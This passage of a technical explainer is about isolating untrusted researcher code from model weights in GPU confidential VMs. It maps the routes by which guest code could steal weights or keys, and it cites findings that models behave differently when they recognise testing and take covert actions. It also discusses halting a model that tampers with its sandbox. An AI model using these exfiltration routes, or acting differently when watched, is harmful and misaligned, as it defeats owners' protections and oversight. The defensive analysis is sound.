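# Running untrusted researcher code beside protected model weights in one GPU confidential virtual machine

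## What a GPU confidential virtual machine protects, and from whom

A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) is a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the computer that runs it. It lets a company process secret data on cloud hardware that someone else owns and administers. In 2023 NVIDIA extended this protection to its graphics processors (GPUs) as GPU confidential computing, which made it practical for large AI models.

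The developer of a model (the "model owner") may want an outside evaluator, auditor or academic (the "researcher") to study it in more depth than a chat window allows. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are among the owner's most valuable secrets, and neither party wants the cloud company to see the weights or the research. So the model owner loads the weights into a confidential VM with a GPU attached, and the researcher runs programs in the same VM. Even if every hardware check passes and the cloud company can read nothing, the researcher's programs may be able to read the weights. The hardware protections do little to prevent this, because their designers set out to stop the cloud company from seeing inside the VM.

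### Encrypted memory and the release of the key

Disk encryption protects data in storage, and network encryption protects it in transit, but data sits in memory in readable form while a program works on it. On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines) can read all of this data. Confidential computing protects it from the host, which here means the cloud operator's hardware, hypervisor and administrators, except for the processor and GPU chips that provide the protection.

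AMD and Intel build support for confidential VMs into their server processors, AMD as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University for the 2026 MLSys conference, describes the mechanism. Each confidential VM has its own temporary key. An encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts what the VM writes to its private memory and decrypts what it reads back. Host software that reads those pages gets no usable data.

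Each virtual machine has one memory encryption key. All programs inside the machine work on decrypted contents, as does the guest kernel, the operating-system kernel they share. The memory encryption therefore does not separate the program that holds the weights from the researcher's code running beside it.

Before sending any weights, the model owner needs to know that the machine at the other end is the right one. Attestation answers this with a signed hardware report of the software that went into the machine. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the sequence for a model that runs on another company's servers:

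1. The model owner builds and signs a guest image, which contains the operating system and the model server (the program that holds the weights and runs the model). The model owner also encrypts the weights and writes a policy that states when the key may go out.
2. The operator of the servers launches a confidential VM from that image, with an approved GPU.
3. A verifier sends a fresh random number. A small client in the guest collects evidence from the processor and the GPU, together with measurements of the guest software, and binds all of it to that number so that nobody can replay an old answer.
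4. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values. Unexpected firmware, a disabled security feature or a revoked certificate leads to rejection.
5. A key service checks the verifier's result and the identity of the requester, then sends the model key into the confidential VM over a secure channel. The model server decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts taking requests.

From then on, the machine holds the weights in readable form. The handshake typically happens once, at startup, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, so it provides no evidence of what any program does afterward.

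### The GPU inside the boundary

A GPU cannot multiply encrypted numbers at any useful speed, so it has to compute on unencrypted weights. The H100, the first NVIDIA GPU with the full confidential mode, does not encrypt its memory either. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), this is because the memory is in the same package as the processor, where common physical attack tools cannot reach it.

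In confidential mode, an NVIDIA GPU sets aside a protected memory region. A firewall on the PCIe connection, which links the GPU to the rest of the computer, blocks the host from that region and from most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the register blocking on an H100 by reading the whole 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned values. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and 1,042 addresses still returned a value. NVIDIA publishes no description of what those remaining registers do, and the researchers asked for one.

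The GPU also restricts how data leave its protected memory region. Once its compute engines have worked inside that region, they cannot access memory outside it. Copy engines move data out and encrypt it on the way.

When the NVIDIA driver loads in the guest, it opens an authenticated session with the GPU's firmware to set up shared keys. The two agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties arrive at a common key over a line that others can hear. A certificate chain that ends in a key fused into the chip shows that the GPU is genuine. Driver and firmware derive all later keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues compiled the full list for the H100. Most of the keys, 32 of them, belong to eight logical copy engines. Each engine has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the kernel, and all channels on the engine share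 them. No key in the list is specific to one program or one user, so any separation between programs on the GPU has to come from another mechanism.

Neither the host nor devices such as the GPU can access a confidential VM's private memory. The driver therefore puts an encrypted copy of the data in a staging buffer (NVIDIA's term is "bounce buffer") in shared memory, which the host can see. The GPU's copy engine fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the protected region. Results travel back the same way.

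This detour slows transfers between the processor and the H100 to roughly 4 gigabytes per second, according to Nertney. The slowdown is far smaller for a model that stays loaded and mostly computes. In NVIDIA's own benchmark of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on its newer B300 GPUs, throughput was between 1.0% and 7.5% lower with confidential mode on. Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper, can skip the staging buffer if the processor supports encryption on the link itself. When one confidential VM has eight GPUs, Blackwell also encrypts the traffic among them, which Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves unencrypted.

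Gu and colleagues examined six paths that data take between the confidential VM and the GPU for anything a hostile host could read or change. Bulk contents were mostly protected. But the driver's commands to the GPU's control processor travel with readable metadata, and a host could tamper with some of it to reorder, repeat or drop commands. Scrubbing, the erasure of GPU memory before reuse, was also visible from outside. They could not determine whether the path that carries the weights is similarly exposed, because it runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, whose central parts are closed source. They tested a single H100 per machine and reported the findings to NVIDIA. The study covers only exposure to the host, and a program already inside the guest does not need to read the staging buffer.

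### The adversary in NVIDIA's threat model

Nertney's 2023 whitepaper covers Hopper. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) updates it for Blackwell, with the same list of threats.

| Threat | Example | NVIDIA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Software attacks | Host software tries to read guest memory or the GPU's protected region | In scope: access checks in the processor, firewall in the GPU |
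| Basic physical attacks | A bus analyzer records traffic on the PCIe link | In scope: 256-bit AES-GCM encryption |
| Software rollback | The host loads old firmware with known flaws | In scope: signed firmware, with versions in the attestation report |
| Cryptographic attacks | An observer looks for repeated messages under one key | In scope: an input to the cipher changes with every message |
| Data rollback and replay | The host records a valid message and sends it again later | In scope: both ends count messages, so an old one fails to decrypt |
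| Sophisticated physical attacks | Somebody opens the chip package and probes the memory inside | Out of scope |
| Denial of service | The host cuts the power or the network | Out of scope |

The term "software attacks" probably does not cover attacks by a hostile program inside the guest, though the words could include them. In both editions, NVIDIA aims to protect "all application code and data in the VM instance" from being read or altered "by the host". The software attacks that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe are attempts to reach memory or GPUs that do not belong to the attacker's own machine. A program in the same confidential VM as the model does not need to reach outside its own machine, because the GPU already belongs to that machine.

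Gu and colleagues note that the confidential VM has every privilege needed to configure the GPU. This makes it part of the trusted computing base, the hardware and software whose failure would break the protection, so an attacker who takes over the VM also defeats the GPU's safeguards. They add that many published attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, including code injection, assume an attacker who shares an execution domain with the victim and has direct access to the GPU. A cloud operator would first have to break into the guest, but a researcher whose code is allowed to run there is already inside it.

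NVIDIA's current documentation is more explicit than either whitepaper. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a chapter of a deployment guide that NVIDIA last updated on June 1, 2026, the company lists what confidential computing does not protect against:

- a malicious guest image from the model provider
- "vulnerable inference code inside the CVM" (CVM being the confidential VM)
- an application that logs the data it handles
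- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service
- side channels and physical attack

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for confidential containers, a parallel guide for container clusters, repeats the exclusion of vulnerable inference code.

The item on vulnerable code is the closest NVIDIA comes to addressing the researcher's case. It concerns a flaw in the model owner's own software that could let an outsider in. Researcher code, meaning any program the researcher supplies, already runs inside the virtual machine, and it may be hostile or badly written. If the protection does not cover a bug in the model server, there is no reason to expect it to cover researcher code running beside that server.

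The same chapter has a table of seven parties and what each may and may not see. None of them runs their own code inside the guest while being barred from the weights. The application developer builds the gateway through which requests arrive and does not get readable weights, and the end user supplies prompts. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires any component with access to readable weights, prompts or intermediate tensors to be inside the attested boundary. This rule covers a program that reads a model's internals, but it doesn't specify how much access one component inside the boundary should have to another.

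NVIDIA designed the product for a company that ships a finished model to servers it does not control, so these limits are not defects. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies a locked-down guest that fits this use, with remote login disabled, no root shell, and no support for splitting the GPU. Letting a researcher run programs in the guest is a different use, and the model owner has to separate the researcher's code from the weights.

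### Why researchers want their code beside the model

Some evaluators want more than prompt access because they think text output alone no longer gives them enough information. Keeping researchers outside and letting them send prompts would be simpler, and plenty of useful testing works that way.

The usual term for what they want is white-box access, which in its broad sense covers any access to a model's internals beyond its text output. Those internals include the weights themselves, activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes an input) and gradients (which show how small changes to the weights would alter the result). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use the word more narrowly and propose three levels:

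- **AL1**: black-box access, in which the evaluator sends queries and reads outputs, with minimal information about the model. They think it may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model.
- **AL2**: grey-box access, with a limited view of internals such as activations or the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, plus substantial information. This might suit a release with a significant jump in capability.
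- **AL3**: full access to activations and gradients, the ability to fine-tune the model, and comprehensive information. They reserve it for cases such as a step change in capability, or a release decision that hangs on the results.

They argue for the higher levels largely because evaluations can miss dangerous capabilities (false negatives). They acknowledge that deeper access creates more opportunities for tampering, reverse engineering and theft of weights, but they judge these risks unlikely and probably manageable, in part through interfaces that expose internals without handing over the parameters.

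*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which the evaluation company Apollo Research wrote with AVERI, bases its argument on a narrower and more urgent problem. Recent models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Nobody can run that experiment through an ordinary chat interface. Reading a model's written reasoning can also miss awareness of testing. When Anthropic examined activations in its Mythos Preview model, it found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words.

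Apollo Research sells evaluations of this kind, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The o3 result is still hard to dismiss, because the experiment changes the model's reasoning and measures the effect on its behavior. At a minimum, the company wants access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and intermediate activations, as well as the means to steer a model's internal state where the developer uses such methods itself. It says little about how to provide this access safely. It expects that sensitive work could take place in protected, isolated environments, and leaves their design to the research community.

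Neither group explicitly asks to run arbitrary programs next to the weights, but the work makes this desirable. Activations are bulky, with one large set of numbers per layer for every word the model processes, so it is much easier to analyze them where they are produced than to export them. New methods also need debugging. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators use longer access periods to design, adapt and rerun their own tests, and that the developer's staff have limited time to support outsiders. A researcher who must ask those staff to implement every change will try few ideas.

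### What the researcher may want to hide

Researchers also have reason to distrust the model owner. A set of test questions loses value if the model owner sees it and can train the next model on the answers. An unpublished probing method may be the researcher's main asset. An auditor checking a company's claims has good reason not to show the company each test in advance.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats data protection and model protection as separate aspects of running a model confidentially. In NVIDIA's arrangement, data protection is weaker than it looks. The model provider should not have access to the customer's data stores or logs, but it writes the guest image, whose software handles every prompt in readable form. NVIDIA excludes malicious guest images from the threats the technology protects against. An image that secretly copied a researcher's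 prompts to the model provider would pass attestation as long as it matched the measurements the model provider had approved.

A researcher can also ask for source review, an outside audit or reproducible builds, which let a reviewer confirm that given source code produces the measured image. NVIDIA expects the parties to agree on signed software, permitted network paths and logging rules without reading all of each other's source code, but says high-assurance deployments may need these further checks. Model owners who also consider their inference code secret will be reluctant to agree to them. Model owners will also want to inspect the researcher's programs before they run, as well as any data that leaves the confidential VM (egress). Each inspection shows them some of the prompts and methods the researcher hoped to keep private.

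## How code inside the machine can reach the weights

The weights reach the confidential VM encrypted and end up decrypted in GPU memory. On the way they pass through several places in the guest, and a program running there can steal them wherever it can read the decrypted weights or their decryption key. Two published designs describe this route. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives general principles for running a secret model, and NVIDIA's guide to deploying proprietary models on self-hosted virtual machines describes one specific setup.

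Neither design covers a researcher working beside the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings. NVIDIA's *Scope* excludes fine-tuning and any features for isolating users who share a model server.

### From encrypted file to GPU memory

According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the encrypted weight files can be part of the guest image, sit on encrypted storage that the guest mounts, or come from a download service after boot. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that nobody can decrypt the files without the key, so they consider ordinary cloud storage sufficient. Researcher code that can read only these files cannot use the weights without the key, but a thief could keep a copy and wait for the key to leak.

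In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the key service encrypts the model key with a temporary public key from the attestation document. Once the program in the confidential VM decrypts the model key, the key is readable in the guest's memory. A typical 256-bit key is 32 bytes, while the weights of a large model run to hundreds of gigabytes or more. A program that got hold of the key could send it out in one short message, even under a cap on the volume of outgoing data, and anyone with a copy of the encrypted weights could then decrypt them elsewhere.

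Researcher code might also request the key directly. An attestation report describes the whole machine, no matter which program requested it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential VMs in public clouds, notes that privileged containers in Microsoft's Azure service can request reports directly from the hardware. A privileged program that could do this and contact the key service might pass as the model server. NVIDIA's key service also checks the requester's identity, but a privileged program in the same virtual machine could probably read the credentials used for that check.

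For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when the weights need decrypting. That would suit research sessions, because the owner could load the model and disconnect the service before any researcher code starts. For models that need the top two of the five security levels that the research organization RAND defined in 2024, they also recommend that the key originate inside the protected environment and stay there. This is harder to combine with research sessions, because the key service and the researcher code would share a kernel if that environment were the confidential VM where the researcher works.

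Where decryption happens determines how many programs can read the decrypted weights. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*, a design for NVIDIA's software for training models across organizations, encrypts whole storage partitions. Once the guest unlocks such a partition, its files look like ordinary files to every program in the guest. The kernel also keeps recently read file contents in an in-memory page cache, and with partition encryption the cached copy is plaintext. Only file permissions then separate researcher code from the weights. If the model server instead decrypts the files inside its own process, the page cache holds ciphertext.

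Some model servers also write plaintext temporary files, for example when they convert weights to another format. NVIDIA's guide allows this if the files stay in the guest's own temporary storage, and its validated configuration uses a file system that exists only in memory. Cleanup happens at shutdown, which is too late if the guest runs untrusted code, because a plaintext copy could remain there for the whole session. The owner should have the server delete these files before researcher code starts.

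The weights also pass through the model server's ordinary memory. With NVIDIA's GPUs, the server decrypts the weights there, and the driver encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU. This is because the GPU relies on the protected environment on the main processor to establish trust and manage the flow of data, according to Intel's documentation for its attestation service. In an alternative that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the GPU would obtain the key itself, and programs on the main processor would only pass ciphertext along. A server that frees its copy after loading exposes the weights for less time, but some servers keep one so that they can swap layers in and out of a GPU that is too small for the whole model.

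Code inside the guest can ignore the encrypted staging buffer, because the same data is readable in the model server's memory before it is encrypted. The weights are plaintext again in GPU memory for as long as the model is loaded. The GPU's firewall blocks the host from that memory, but the guest's driver controls which guest programs can address which parts of it.

### What each position in the guest exposes

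Researcher code could run in five positions in the guest. The table lists them from least to most exposure of the weights, for an ordinary Linux guest without known flaws.

| Secret in readable form | Another user | Same user, separate process | Same Python process | Root | Guest kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model key in the server's memory | No | Depends on debugging rules | Yes, until the server erases it | Yes | Yes |
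| Decrypted files and page cache | Depends on file permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights in the server's CPU memory | No | Depends on debugging rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights in GPU memory | No | Depends on debugging rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boundary that has to hold | Kernel, file permissions, GPU driver, model server | The same, plus limits on debugging | None exists | None in an ordinary guest | None in an ordinary guest |

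A separate user account is the safest of these positions for researcher code. The code could then reach the weights only through a careless file permission or a flaw in the software that enforces the separation. That software includes the model server, because it accepts the researcher's requests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in how the server parses incoming data could let an attacker run code inside it or extract its memory. They warn that flaws in the kernel, Docker or PyTorch also endanger everything in the machine.

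Two programs running under the same account can normally read and overwrite each other's files. Linux has traditionally also let one inspect the other's memory, as a debugger does. Ubuntu, the guest system in NVIDIA's reference setup, by default lets a program inspect only the memory of its own child processes. Researcher code could still alter a script or library that the model server loads the next time it starts. A model owner can create this risk by accident by starting both programs in one container under one account.

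Interpretability code usually runs in the same Python process as the model, because common tools attach small functions to the model's layers to collect activations. The model is an ordinary Python object with the weights among its attributes, so code that can read activations can usually read the weights as easily. Python has no reliable way to hide an object from other code in the same process. Marking an attribute as private in its name is only a convention, and libraries written in other languages can read the process's memory directly, so any restriction has to limit what the code can contain before it runs.

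Root, the administrator account, can read every file and the memory of every process, and can replace the model server. The owner can configure Linux to load only signed kernel modules, which makes it harder for root to take over the kernel, but root can read the weights without taking over the kernel. Root inside a container has less power if the container system maps it to an ordinary account outside.

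The guest kernel controls the memory layout of every process and runs the GPU driver, so all the separations in the table depend on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set a stricter requirement, that other processes, "including the operating system kernel", should have no access to the model's parameters. A confidential VM denies the host's kernel this access, but the guest's own kernel still has it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that treating a whole VM as the protected environment adds an operating system and its services to the attack surface, and that a leaner environment could avoid this. To keep the weights from someone who controls the guest kernel, the owner needs a boundary outside that kernel's control, such as a hardware privilege level beneath it or a second virtual machine.

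### What the launch measurement leaves open

The model owner might hope that attestation would catch misbehaving researcher code. The measurements in an attestation report are hashes, short fingerprints of each piece of software. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), an account of testing a secret model with secret prompts in a confidential VM, describes the usual chain. Each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, and the hardware signs the result. In NVIDIA's guide, the chain covers the bootloader, kernel, drivers, service definitions and inference server, and any configuration that matters to the key policy.

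A hash identifies a program, but many programs, such as the Python interpreter, take further instructions after they start. If the measured image contains Python and the researcher sends a script later, the launch measurement is the same for a script that computes averages and one that copies the weights. NVIDIA's FLARE documentation gives a related warning that the basic attestation of a confidential VM does not cover application binaries and data on disk unless the designers add them, and calls this a significant risk for sensitive uses.

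Full virtual machines make the problem worse because they keep loading software while they run. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), which describes a design for parties that do not trust each other, notes that cloud customers often get guarantees about the platform and its launch state but see little or none of the code that runs.

An attack after launch may not show up in the attestation report. For example, an hour into the session, researcher code could exploit a bug in the model server and make it run different instructions in memory, without changing any file. If the model owner then asked for a new report, the hardware would sign the original launch measurement again. The random number in the request proves only that the signature is fresh.

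Pattern Labs and Anthropic repeat the condition that, for RAND's top two security levels, all code in the protected environment must be "prespecified, audited, and signed". The audit must show that the code does not leak the weights and uses them only as the AI workload requires. A machine that accepts arbitrary scripts from a researcher fails this condition even if its attestation report is perfect.

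### Measurement after launch

Run-time measurement registers let a confidential VM continue recording measurements after launch. Intel's TDX gives each VM four. AMD's SEV-SNP has no equivalent, so systems on AMD processors usually rely on a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that records measurements on ordinary computers.

Software cannot write a value of its choice into such a register. It can only extend the register, which combines the old value *R* with a new measurement *m*:

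*R*′ = hash(*R* followed by *m*)

The register's final value depends on every measurement and on their order. Because nobody can reverse the hash, a program cannot remove an entry or return the register to an earlier value without restarting the machine. A verifier receives the register's value and a log of the entries, recomputes the chain from the log, and checks that the result matches the register. If the guest measures each researcher script before running it, the model owner gets lasting evidence of which scripts ran.

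*Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that a system can also seal a key to a particular state of these registers, so that the key is available only while they hold the expected values. In a research session, the guest could load the weights and then extend a register before starting any researcher code. This would make the key unavailable, but the weights would remain in memory.

The record is reliable only if the program that takes the measurements is. On Linux that program is usually the kernel, through a feature called the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). *PDRIMA* (2025), a paper on run-time measurement for Arm processors, notes that IMA and its extensions depend on a correct kernel. An attacker who controls the kernel cannot erase earlier entries but can stop adding new ones, and the registers then keep showing the last state that was accurately recorded. PDRIMA also cites work by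 Eckel and colleagues to measure text files that IMA does not cover. This is relevant to researcher code because a Python script is a text file that the interpreter reads.

A virtual TPM adds another piece of software to trust. According to *SoK*, run-time measurements on Azure require implicit trust in the layer that emulates the TPM. Azure's attestation service is also closed source, so users cannot reproduce its measurement.

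*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) shows how much work it takes to keep measurements reliable once the measured program becomes hostile. The design puts the measuring code and its records in a protected domain that the application cannot change. It must also block five kinds of attack: direct changes to the records, jumps into unintended parts of the measuring code, system calls that alter permissions, misuse of signals and exceptions, and inputs that cause a trusted service to corrupt its own state. The security argument covers single applications on Arm chips, so it does not transfer directly to a confidential VM with a GPU. But the measuring code must be out of the attacker's reach there too, so it cannot run under the guest kernel if the attacker might gain root or control of that kernel.

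### The idea of an automatic halt

Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help contain highly advanced models during tests of, for example, their hacking skills. They write that if a model tried to adjust "its harness, weights, or sandbox", the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop immediately. The harness is the software that runs the test, and the sandbox is the restricted space around the model. If this were true, it would also protect the model owner from researcher code that tampers with its surroundings.

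The paper, however, describes hashing each layer only when it loads. It also gives a counterexample in which an administrator logs in remotely and changes the code after the machine has sent out its signed hash. A model that gained the same privileges could do the same. In the paper's procedure, the parties also upload the weights and test code after requesting the signed hash, so the hash covers neither.

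Even a mismatch would not by itself stop the machine, because the verifier normally makes its comparison once, at startup. To stop a running machine, something outside it has to keep requesting new evidence and have the power to shut it down. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes part of this, with operators watching for regular attestation signals from each guest. Fortanix, which supplies attestation and key management in that setup, makes a stronger claim on its product page, that the slightest deviation from the verified attestation will cause the key to be revoked and the workload terminated.

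That is the vendor's description of its own product, and a deviation that produces no new measurement would presumably go unnoticed. Revoking a key also doesn't stop a machine that is already running, because it has already decrypted the weights and no longer needs the key. In the acceptance tests in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, a disabled key makes decryption fail "during boot or startup".

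An automatic halt could still catch some tampering. This would require a component that the model cannot touch to measure the harness and sandbox repeatedly, and an outside verifier to cut the machine off when a report was wrong or missing. The halt would be much less useful against theft of the weights, because reading them doesn't change any code, so the measurements would stay the same.

### Why nobody holds root

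Root can read everything, so the parties have to agree on who gets root access. Usually nobody does, as in NVIDIA's locked-down guest. NVIDIA's acceptance tests require that attempts to get in through remote login, debugging tools, the console or a memory dump either fail or go through an emergency procedure that exposes neither the model nor the keys. Under NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the operator can relaunch or replace the VM in an emergency but gets no interactive access that bypasses the model owner's protections. NVIDIA's FLARE design likewise has no shell and opens only listed network ports.

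The rule against root access makes sense when neither side trusts the other. A researcher with root could take the weights, and a model owner with root could read the researcher's prompts and methods. Either could also change the software after the other had checked the attestation report, which would make the report worthless. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, the party that launches and pays for the machine can turn it off but has no other special privilege.

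The rule applies to people, but some programs still run as root, typically including the one that starts all the others and the one that sets up the GPU driver. Researcher code must not be able to make these programs act on its behalf. The researcher also has to check that the model owner, who builds and hardens the image, has not left itself a backdoor. If a reproducible build is not possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest analyzing the compiled program or using a build from a third party.

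Researchers lose some flexibility under this arrangement. Installing a system package or a different GPU driver normally takes root, so the model owner has to do it when building the image. NVIDIA's guide then requires the owner to record and approve the new measurement before production keys become available again. Researchers can often install Python libraries in a personal directory without root, which is quicker, but the launch measurement does not cover those libraries.

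A research image can stay approved after its project ends. If the key service still accepts the image's measurement a year later, an attacker who knows of a flaw in the image can launch it, receive the key and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. To prevent it, the owner has to remove each research image from the key policy when the project ends.

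## Processes, containers and system-call filters under one kernel

The simplest way to separate researcher code from the weights is for the model owner to run the model server and the researcher code under separate Linux accounts, which needs no special hardware. The two exchange messages only through a local socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. Containers and system-call filters can further limit what the researcher code can reach. But the guest kernel enforces nearly all of these restrictions, so one serious flaw in it can defeat them all.

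### Two accounts and a socket

Every Linux process has its own set of memory addresses. The kernel keeps tables that map those addresses to physical memory, and the processor applies the tables on every read and write. Researcher code has no address that maps to the model server's memory, so an ordinary read cannot reach the weights.

Separate accounts also keep researcher code from inspecting the server's memory as a debugger would. The owner can turn off debugging of running processes for everyone until the next restart, and can stop the server from writing its memory to disk when it crashes.

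When a local socket appears as a file, file permissions decide who may connect. *Managed GPU Partitions on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, from Ghaf, a software platform of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, uses this pattern on a small NVIDIA computer. One background program manages the GPU. At startup, it loads a fixed set of plugins before opening a socket to the members of one user group. A model server could likewise finish loading and decrypting the weights before it accepts any connection.

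The message format matters because the server now takes input from code that may be hostile. PyTorch users often save arrays in Python's pickle format, and loading a pickle file can run code hidden inside it. A researcher might send a steering vector, a list of numbers that the server adds to the model's activations to change its behavior. If the server unpickles it carelessly, the researcher's code may run in the process that holds the weights. Sending plain arrays with a declared size avoids this problem.

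These measures do not remove bugs in the server itself. In May 2026 NVIDIA released fixes for its drivers and for two of its programs for running models, Triton Inference Server and TensorRT-LLM. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing capacity for scientists, told its security contacts about the fixes.

### What containers and filters add

A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine. Linux builds that view from namespaces, each of which covers one kind of resource. Several are useful here:

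- With its own process namespace, the researcher code cannot list the model server's processes or send them signals.
- With its own file-system view, it finds only the directories that the owner put there. The encrypted weights and the server's temporary files can be absent altogether.
- With a network namespace that has no connections, it can reach neither the internet nor services on the guest's local network ports. The socket to the model server still works if the owner places its file inside the container.

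The owner should also make the container's disk read-only, apart from a scratch directory of limited size. Researcher code then cannot alter a library that the model server will load later or leave a changed program behind for the next session. Removing network access helps even after a successful attack, because code that has read the weights still has to get them out of the machine. It helps less with the model key, which is short enough to fit in an approved result.

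Programs use system calls to ask the kernel to open a file, start a process or allocate memory. Linux has more than 300 of these calls, and a flaw in any of them may let a program take control of the kernel. The Linux feature seccomp lets the owner attach a list of permitted calls to a process, and the kernel refuses the rest. A script that reads activations and computes statistics needs only a fraction of the available calls. The list should also keep the script from creating new user namespaces, because these give an ordinary program access to kernel code that normally only root can use.

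Leaving code out of the kernel also reduces the number of flaws that untrusted code could exploit. Ubuntu's *USN-8748-1* (2026), a September notice about the Linux kernel for NVIDIA systems, lists fixes to more than a dozen parts of the kernel, most of them network protocols or file systems for clusters and file sharing. A sealed research guest has little use for these parts, and an owner who had built the kernel without them would have avoided their flaws before anyone reported them.

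### gVisor as a second kernel in software

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, goes further than a filter. It puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. gVisor's *GPU Support* and its older design documents call the system under the sandbox the "host", which in a confidential VM means the guest and its kernel.

When a sandboxed program makes a system call, gVisor redirects it to a process called the sentry, which is in effect a version of the Linux kernel written in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors common in C. The sentry handles the call and, when necessary, makes its own calls to the real kernel. A seccomp filter limits which calls the sentry can make. An attacker would therefore usually have to take over the sentry and then find a flaw in the real kernel that the few permitted calls can reach.

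gVisor gives CVE-2022-0185 as an example. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalog of security flaws.) Exploiting this kernel flaw takes system calls that deal with namespaces. A sandboxed program that makes them gets the sentry's version, without the flaw. If the attacker has already taken over the sentry, the filter blocks the calls on their way to the real kernel.

The sentry can run sandboxed programs in ordinary processes or with hardware virtualization. A confidential VM usually cannot start virtual machines of its own, so the owner would have to use ordinary processes. gVisor supports all of its GPU features in that mode.

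### The driver interface that GPU code needs

Researcher code that computes on the GPU has to use the NVIDIA driver, a large body of code in the guest kernel. It reaches the driver through device files, mostly with `ioctl`, a system call for device-specific requests. By default, NVIDIA's driver installation lets every account on the machine open these files, so a separate user account is not enough to keep researcher code away from the driver. The owner also has to restrict access to the device files or leave them out of the container.

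gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a design document for GPU support, records 14 types of request from a minimal CUDA program to the main driver module. One of these types gives access to a second level of many further commands. Another creates objects inside the driver, and each class of object has its own parameters and code.

gVisor handles these requests with a component called nvproxy. It copies each request into the sentry, adjusts memory addresses where necessary, and forwards the request to the real driver. It refuses any request that the engineers have not implemented. This removes parts of the driver that CUDA programs rarely use, but the driver still processes everything that nvproxy lets through.

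The sentry's seccomp filter is a weaker backstop for GPU driver requests than for ordinary system calls. It can check a request's type, which is a number in the call itself, but not the second-level command, which is in a memory structure that the filter cannot read. An attacker who had taken over the sentry could therefore send the driver second-level commands that nvproxy normally refuses. Most data for the GPU travels through memory that the driver maps directly into the program, rather than through these requests.

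The weights also sit in the memory of the GPU that the researcher code would use. By default, the driver stops one program from using GPU objects that another program created. gVisor leaves this separation to the driver and the hardware, and its design document lists extra isolation between GPU workloads as a non-goal. The engineers considered having the sentry track every object in case the driver's own rules proved inadequate. According to the current documentation, gVisor adds no hardware-level isolation, does not validate the buffers that the GPU reads and writes directly, and is much less effective against flaws in the NVIDIA driver than against flaws in Linux.

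The model server's own design could weaken the separation. Copying activations through the CPU is slow in confidential mode, so a developer might prefer to share GPU memory with the researcher code. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) lists the CUDA functions for this as supported when the confidential VM has a single GPU, but unsupported in Hopper's multi-GPU mode. However, CUDA shares whole blocks of memory and may pack several small allocations into one block, so a server sharing one array of activations could unintentionally share neighboring data too.

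The gVisor project describes the overhead for GPU work as negligible, but its GPU documentation includes no measurements. The claim is plausible for a program that spends most of its time computing on the GPU, since nvproxy does little with each request and the GPU then runs at its normal speed. It is less likely to hold for code that opens thousands of small files, because the sentry must handle each of those calls.

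gVisor's GPU support has grown since Perot (2023), in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*, ran an image generator inside the sandbox. At that time the developers had tested only some PyTorch workloads. gVisor now supports most CUDA applications, and gVisor's *Package nvproxy* includes the H100 among the supported GPUs. The GPU documentation does not mention confidential mode, so a model owner would have to test the combination.

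### Known flaws in the container toolkit and the driver

A container usually needs two pieces of NVIDIA software to use the GPU. The Container Toolkit adds the device files and driver libraries to the container, and the driver then handles the program's requests while the program runs. Both have had serious flaws in the past two years.

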